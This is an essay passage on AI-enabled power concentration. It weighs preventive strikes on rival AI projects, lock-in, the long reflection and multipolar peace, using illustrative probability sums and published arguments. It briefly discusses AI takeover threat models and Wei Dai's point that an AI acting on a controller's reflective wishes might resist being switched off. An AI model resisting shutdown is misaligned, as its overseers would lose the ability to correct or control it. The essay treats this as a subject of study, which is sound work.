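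A ban could also become permanent without anyone planning it. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a ruling group could secure a few decades of stability first and extend it later, and might never clearly decide to lock anything in. If a ban lasts 50 years under 12 successive leaders, and each has a 5% chance of making the control permanent, there is about a 46% chance that one of them does, even if the leader who ordered the strike was sincere.

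The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that this century may settle much of the future even if humanity avoids extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the future's value (how widely possible outcomes differ in how good or bad they are) to fall by about a third over the century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of them: AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability of people to alter themselves permanently. MacAskill isn't very confident that these things will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough that preparing for them is very valuable.

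The strike would immediately concentrate power and soon afterwards create an institution that AI enforces. But it might delay the other items on the list. If the ban covered settling space and creating new kinds of minds, people would have longer to decide whether they wanted either. The strike could therefore increase one danger of lock-in while reducing several others. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists several ways to keep humanity's options open, including preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space and making explicitly temporary commitments. A temporary ban could help with the last two without preventing autocracy.

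The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about permanent lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so it couldn't rule forever. This corrects a loose use of "forever", but it wouldn't be much comfort to the people living in the meantime. Hanson's more serious complaint is that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. Any institution able to prevent one culture from permanently displacing the rest would need much of the power it was meant to keep anyone from having.

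*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* is more pessimistic than either of them. It puts the chance of an eternal dystopia at over 90% if a limited AI halts dangerous research but can't help people find the right values. Drones would crush rebellions, companies would exploit simulated people, and cults would use machines to invent ever more persuasive beliefs. When the halt ended, whoever was in charge would impose the results on the universe. The essay gives no calculation for the 90%, and its own remedy, putting a small group of altruistic people who know philosophy well in charge, would let that group's views strongly influence the outcome. The essay is right, though, that stopping rival AI projects doesn't make people wise or kind. They would have time to reflect, but under conditions that might make their values worse.

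### Why the winners might still be in a hurry

Even a victorious group that sincerely wanted a long reflection might not get one. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* starts from very generous assumptions. A group keeps enhancing its members' intelligence and eventually builds a limited AI that removes every outside threat. The AI turns them into digital minds, keeps them calm and sane, and gives them unlimited time. A majority of the group can then vote to launch a sovereign AI.

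As a precaution, the group tries each new method of enhancement on only a quarter of its members. The latest members to be enhanced discover that the method has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude them from the decision, so the enhanced members have a reason to get a sovereign launched quickly, while they can still influence the details. They are also the group's cleverest members and probably its most persuasive. They can argue truthfully that further enhancement might produce minds with alien values. The group may then launch a popular design that nobody has properly examined.

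The essay argues that cleverness may not save them from a bad design. Building an AI that pursues a particular goal takes different skills from predicting what would happen if it did, just as landing a man on the moon takes different skills from predicting how the landing will affect society. The essay's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. In this version, the AI would settle disagreements through a kind of parliament. Nobody noticed for years that the design gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake.

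The story depends on a long series of assumptions. The essay notes that the changed members might confess, and says it describes one scenario in detail only to show that such scenarios exist. A second example, which needs no enhanced minds, is closer to what a government would face. An electorate controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch a sovereign. A large majority favours one design, but a minority with different values grows every year.

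Suppose 72% of voters favour the design and their share falls by one percentage point a year. These supporters have a little over five years to act, even though no outside enemy threatens them. Say they value their own design at 10 if it works, the minority's at 3, and one with a serious hidden flaw at 0. If their design has a 20% chance of such a flaw, launching it now is worth 8 on average. Waiting until researchers have checked everything is worth 10 if the supporters still control the outcome and 3 if the minority does. Launching now is therefore better for them if they think waiting carries more than about a 29% chance of losing control.

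This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, but inside a single electorate. Democracies have seen milder versions. In 1801, after John Adams had lost the presidency, his party created new federal judgeships and filled them in the last weeks before Thomas Jefferson took office. Jefferson's party abolished the judgeships the following year, but a sovereign AI might be harder to abolish.

A stricter voting rule would reduce the pressure. If launching a sovereign required 90% of the votes, neither side in the example could launch one, and the majority would gain nothing by hurrying. But perhaps no design would ever win 90%, and then the ban could continue indefinitely and keep whoever ran it in power. The government could ease this problem by letting people change ordinary parts of the ban by simple majority and requiring near-unanimity only for steps that nobody could undo. This would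 help only if the government couldn't suspend the rule when it was losing.

### When declining is a decision too

Soares would reply that a government can't escape the problem by doing nothing. It knows what its AI could do, and if it lets a dangerous project continue, it has chosen to accept the result. He thinks anyone with such power faces an enormous moral hazard, but should find a plan that deals with the hazard rather than let the world end. One of his readers goes further and sees nothing wrong with a small group making large decisions about the future, as long as it makes them well.

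Holding back involves a moral judgement too, because a government that declines to strike must still decide how many deaths to risk and whose wishes to respect. The need for moral judgement is therefore not a reason to prefer holding back over striking. But it doesn't follow that the government would be equally to blame for killing people and for failing to prevent a rival from killing them. Many moral views treat killing as worse, while utilitarians generally don't, so anyone who assumes the two are equal is taking a side in that dispute.

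Declining to strike also leaves more decisions for later, at least for a while. A government that waits this year may still be able to strike next year, when it knows more about its rivals, but it can't take back a strike. Waiting loses this advantage if rivals are about to become too strong to stop. Even then, the government can strengthen its defences or negotiate inspections instead of attacking, and the rivals might manage some moral reflection without any of them dominating the others.

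If the government wants to keep moral questions open, it has to compare the chance of lock-in with and without a strike. Suppose it sees a 46% chance that its own leaders would make their control permanent after a strike. Striking then makes lock-in less likely only if, without a strike, the chance that somebody else would lock in their values is higher than 46%. Few governments would estimate these chances fairly, since most think better of their own successors than of foreign rulers.

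A government might answer that lock-in under its own values would be better than lock-in under a tyrant's. It may be right, and most people would agree if the tyrant were bad enough. But the government would then be launching its strike to make its own values prevail, and it could no longer claim that it was only buying time for everyone to think.

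## Can rivals hold still long enough for moral reflection?

Suppose the government and its rivals all decide against the strike. Several controllers now have obedient AI, and none can dominate the others. Each says it will leave the deepest moral questions open. Nobody has to trust a single ruler with humanity's future, but the peace must last until people have finished thinking, and no controller must do anything irreversible before then.

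### How long the peace has to last

If the peace has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting that long is 90%. A breakdown means a war, a successful bid for dominance, or anything else that leaves people unable to decide the moral questions.

More rivals mean more pairs that might fight. Three rivals form three pairs, but nine form 36. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of breaking the peace each year, three rivals have a 94% chance of staying at peace for 20 years, and nine have a 49% chance.

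These figures assume that every pair is equally dangerous, that breakdowns are independent and that the risk never changes. Real pairs differ a great deal. Britain and France, for example, both have nuclear weapons but hardly worry about each other. Breakdowns can also have a common cause, such as a fault in software that many governments use. For a given risk per pair, a common cause makes 20 peaceful years more likely, because breakdowns then tend to coincide. If all 36 pairs always broke down together or not at all, the nine rivals' chance of staying at peace for 20 years would be 98% instead of 49%, though a breakdown would be far worse.

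Whether peace survives a long wait depends most on whether the annual risk of it breaking down falls. If that risk began at 1% and halved every 20 years, the peace would have a 68% chance of lasting a century and about a 67% chance of lasting indefinitely. A constant annual risk of 0.1%, though much lower at first, would leave only a 37% chance of the peace lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of it lasting 10,000.

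The risk might fall as governments install better defences, get used to inspections and learn from their mistakes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. But new weapons and new leaders could raise the risk again.

### Whether each rival could keep its share

A controller may break the peace because it fears losing influence while it waits. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considers whether people who don't yet know what they want can compete with an AI that does. If humans controlled 99% of the world's resources and a disobedient AI controlled 1%, the humans could form 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. Each group would instruct its own obedient AI to copy whatever the disobedient AI did to gain resources. By symmetry, the humans should keep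 about 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

To postpone deciding what they value, groups would need what Christiano calls flexible influence, such as money or computing power that they could later use for any purpose. Rival governments could apply the same reasoning to each other. A government with 20% of the world's resources could have its AI copy its rivals' investments and still have about 20% decades later, without having decided what to use them for. Waiting would also sacrifice little in the very long run. Christiano thinks our decisions might speed up or delay space settlement by decades, while the stars change over billions of years.

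He considers this a plausible starting point and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that AI might not be obedient, but this case assumes that it is. Several others could still arise between controllers of obedient AI.

| Exception | How it might arise between rivals | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Someone changes what a controller wants, and her AI obediently serves the new aim | She could cut herself off from other people, but might not accept the cost |
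| Unequal persuasion | A simple ideology wins converts more easily than a subtle one | More important than manipulation |
| Extreme threats | A government with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Unsure how serious |
| Recklessness | A ruler takes risks with the world that careful rivals won't take | Probably minor |
| Unity | A group with simple shared aims acts as one while others bargain | Probably minor |
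| Changing values | The next generation wants something different | Less worrying, since later generations may be wiser |

One reader complained that this treatment buries the most important exception, a surprise attack by a small group that wipes out everyone else. Another replied that Christiano's list covers it. A government can't copy a successful first strike after suffering it, so it can copy that strategy only by striking first. Strategy-stealing therefore does little to reduce the fear of an imminent attack, though it does weaken the motive for preventive war, because a government that expects to keep its share has less reason to fear the future.

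Keeping a share also requires keeping up with the fastest-growing rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine automated factories that can build copies of themselves in two years. If a country uses 75% of its factories to build more, its stock of factories grows by 75% every two years. A rival that started level but used only 25% this way would have about a 29th as many factories after 20 years. The slower country could have reinvested as much, but its people might have preferred more goods or cleaner rivers. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that authoritarian countries may grow faster for reasons like these, which could shift power away from democracies. So a government may have to grow as fast as it can now to have a say later in how the resulting wealth is used.

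### A hundred separate AGIs

Some people think having many controllers offers protection. *Resilience via fragmented power* argues that a small group can neither dominate nor destroy a world where power is fragmented. *All Watched Over* (2026) adds that developers have to build in this distribution of power from the start, because a centralised project may never lead to a decentralised future.

Seth Herd had thought AI in many hands was a greater danger than AI under a single controller. Then he heard an interview with Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who fears concentrated power and wants to speed up technologies that help defenders. Afterward, Herd gave more weight to the possibility that a single controller would become a permanent dictator, and he lowered his estimate of the chance that AGI would end up in trustworthy hands.

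One of Herd's readers then proposed a compromise in which about 100 governments, companies and rich individuals each have an AGI. None would have more than a fifth of the total power, so the others could stop anyone who tried to destroy everything. The AGIs would know one another's strength well enough to predict who would win a war, and the weaker side would give way without fighting.

Herd doubted that this arrangement would last more than a few years, though he said he hoped he was wrong. Everyone would want a more capable AGI, if only for defence, and would at least plan new weapons. He still expected attackers to have the advantage. A controller could also disguise an attack so that two of its rivals blamed each other. Even fairly decent controllers would have different hopes for the future, and each might worry that another would try to seize control of it first.

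The earlier arithmetic supports him, if anything. A hundred controllers form 4,950 pairs, and with a 0.1% annual risk per pair, they would have less than a 1% chance of surviving one year. But that assumes every pair is dangerous. If only ten pairs were hostile enough to carry that risk and the rest carried none, the chance of surviving 20 years would be 82%. Alliances and shared interests would matter more than the number of controllers.

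Another reader thought the controllers would merge instead of fighting. As in Fearon's argument, some peaceful division should suit everyone better than war, and better information technology might let each side verify the deal. Herd replied that a controller who cared mostly about the distant future might accept a terrible war in return for control of nearly all of that future, and he also raised the commitment problem. The reader conceded that one party might dominate the merger, depending on the available weapons and how much people cared about near-term deaths.

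*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* doubts that such a balance is possible without watching everyone, because an AI that can improve itself, unlike a firearm, doesn't limit its owner to a small, fixed amount of power. Whoever did the watching would then have the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to prevent. Spreading powerful AI is also hard to reverse, since nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Starting with a few controllers therefore leaves more choices open, provided they don't use the time to make their position permanent.

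### Whether moral thinking can keep pace

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, has two worries that together make a long holding period look difficult. One, which he described in a reply to Christiano, is that obedience may be a handicap in a long competition. An obedient AI respects its controller's short-term wishes, even when they are mistaken. An AI that understood her deeper goals and planned for them could do much better, and so could a disobedient AI pursuing its own goals.

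Christiano answered that a controller can give broad orders. She can tell her AI to make money and keep her in control of the profits, rather than to start a car company. He also wants the AI to serve the preferences she would have after thinking carefully. Dai objected that such an AI might resist her attempt to switch it off if it judged that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. An AI that competed well by acting on such judgments would no longer be obedient in the ordinary sense.

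In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai also argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful AI safely, even AI that obeys them. They have no moral theory without serious problems, and they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising how bad. They care about status more than they admit, and flattery and clever arguments easily mislead them. Neither more time nor AI that sincerely tried to help would necessarily fix these flaws. Dai hopes that humanity has somehow made moral progress over a very long time, and might continue if nobody gains the power to stop it permanently.

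Moral progress has usually been slow. British Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, and Parliament did not vote to abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833, although the arguments had changed little. At the growth rate in the factory example, industry would expand a hundredfold in less than 17 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sunlight falling on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now. Rivals might soon look to space for room to expand, and would have to decide who owned it long before philosophers agreed on how to use it.

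Toby Ord replied to Dai that he agreed with most of this and saw Dai's proposal as part of the long reflection. He too thinks moral progress comes from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and is wary of replacing it with a formal procedure. They may still disagree about the order. Ord's book puts safety before reflection, while Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until it has corrected most of its faults, because people might adopt a bad answer or stop too early out of overconfidence. A long reflection needs the risk of a breakdown to fall quickly, but if Dai is right, that risk might stay high for much of the wait.

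### What the long reflection would demand

Proponents of the long reflection have suggested very different lengths for it. Robin Hanson collects several in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), including estimates from Ord, Dai, MacAskill, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves and her colleagues. The table takes a period near the low end of each estimate and shows the highest constant yearly risk of the peace failing that would still give it a 90% chance of lasting that long.

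| Proponent | Suggested length | Period in the calculation | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Centuries or more | 200 years | 1 in 1,900 |
| Dai | Thousands or millions of years | 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 |
| Greaves and colleagues | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | 10,000 years | 1 in 95,000 |
| MacAskill | Perhaps a million years | 1,000,000 years | 1 in 9.5 million |

Hanson's main objection is that ordinary life is full of changes that nobody can practically undo, because many small choices push in the same direction and transform a society within a few decades. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it would require something that deserved the name "world government". People would also get used to a world where little happened except discussion, and many would come to prefer it. If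 ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) raised similar doubts before Hanson did. Stocker expects that governments would need authoritarian powers to make people give up short-term gains, and he doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy in isolation from ordinary life. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Long reflection*, both critics also object that making humanity safe would probably require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as space and global government, even though the reflection was supposed to come before those decisions.

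Ord anticipated part of this. In a passage Hanson quotes, Ord says that a single world government could increase the danger of tyranny or lock in bad values. He would prefer the fewest binding rules that could stop one or two countries from ruining humanity's future. One of Hanson's readers similarly suggested that a period of reflection could allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that with no limit on cost, perhaps only extinction is irreversible.

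His answer shows that somebody has to decide which changes to forbid, but they needn't forbid them all. A treaty could ban sending self-copying machines to other stars while leaving fashions, families and most laws alone. Hanson's objection is much stronger against stopping almost all change for thousands of years than against a few bans that last for decades.

Even a few bans could be hard to keep if they denied people something they badly wanted. Another reader doubted that anyone would fund research on diseases of old age but ban life extension past 120 until philosophers had approved it. A government that allowed such treatments would soon attract many of the world's richest and most talented people, and its rivals would probably then allow them too. Rules against settling distant stars would be easier to keep, because few people alive today would gain much by breaking them.

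Other defenders of the idea argued that people can live with slow change because most human societies changed slowly before the Industrial Revolution. But those societies fought many wars, and they didn't have AI that could invent weapons. A more modest suggestion was to delay the most powerful AI for a few decades while researchers worked on alignment and ethics. This seems the most realistic version for rivals. Even with a 1% risk of breaking down each year, the peace would have an 82% chance of lasting 20 years.

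### Settling a few questions for now

Rivals can't postpone every decision, even for 20 years. Somebody will want to mine asteroids or create programs that might have feelings, and without a rule, whoever acts first will effectively decide the matter. Governments could agree on temporary answers to a few such questions and leave the rest open.

When the Antarctic Treaty was signed in 1959, seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and some of their claims overlapped. The treaty neither accepts nor rejects those claims, but it bars new claims and military bases while it is in force. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it during the Cold War, and it still holds. It is an encouraging precedent for a pause among rivals, although there was much less to gain from seizing Antarctica than there might be from seizing the solar system.

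One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested in a comment starting with changes that almost nobody considers unethical, such as ending poverty, and not pursuing any single set of values too hard. The reader also wondered about holding later generations to the values of 2026, in case a fanatical ideology took over, but admitted that the idea needed work because earlier civilisations that did this would have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands. Temporary rules with fixed review dates avoid some of this problem, because each generation can correct the last.

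The best time for rivals to agree on a division may be before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two governments have equal chances of gaining control of everything beyond Earth. Each values having all of it at 10, 70% of it at 9, 30% at 6 and none at 0, since the first share is worth the most. If the winner takes everything, the race is worth 5 on average to each. If they agree beforehand that the winner will take 70% and the loser 30%, it is worth 7.5, so both should sign. Once one of them knows it will win, signing would reduce its outcome from 10 to 9, so it may refuse.

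MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a rapid intelligence explosion would make apparently distant problems urgent, and that institutions built for slower change may not cope. This gives rivals another reason to negotiate early. But an early agreement would still face the commitment problem, so it would need the kinds of safeguards that advocates of restraint propose.

### Using obedient AI to shorten the wait

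Herd's plan would keep the holding period short by having obedient AI work out how to build AI with good values. In the meantime, the AI would consult people before doing anything important, a policy he calls "do what I mean and check". Whoever controlled it would have to behave well only until it finished this work.

Herd doesn't think the final values need to be perfect. He expects that an AI aligned with anything close to common human preferences could make the world thousands of times better in most people's eyes. Critics of a similar hope point out that most people seem to accept factory farming, so an AI that served common preferences might spread it. An AI that served people's considered values would end factory farming if they would reject it after careful thought. Otherwise, the animals could be protected only if the people who do care about them had enough influence.

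Value alignment could also decay as each AI designed its successor. One critic told Herd that some change in values is inevitable at every step and that the changes accumulate. Herd agreed that some would occur, but expected each AI to try to preserve its main goal and thought small changes elsewhere would do little harm. Neither could say how much change would be too much. If each step had a 2% chance of a serious, unnoticed error, the chance of at least one in 30 steps would be about 45%.

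It is also uncertain whether AI would speed up moral thinking as much as it speeds up engineering. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* compared the search for our true values to finding the prime factors of a very large number, where even a careful method can miss something crucial. Another reader replied that a number has the same factors whatever method you use, while the right values may depend on how people choose to reflect. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, but moral arguments have no such test, so controllers couldn't easily tell whether their AI had improved their moral judgment or merely persuaded them.

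Rivals would have to agree on the handover as well. A government that gave control to an AI with good values could no longer order an unprovoked attack. This might reassure its neighbours if they could inspect the AI, but they might doubt the inspection or dislike its values. Each government might prefer to hand over control only if the others did, which would be another stag hunt.

The case for hurrying depends on how dangerous the wait is. Suppose researchers could finish a design in five years with a 40% chance of a serious flaw, or in 20 years with a 10% chance. If there are nine rivals and each pair has a 0.1% yearly risk of war, the quick plan has about a 50% chance of producing a sound design without a war, and the careful plan has about 44%. With three rivals, the chances are about 59% for the quick plan and 85% for the careful one.
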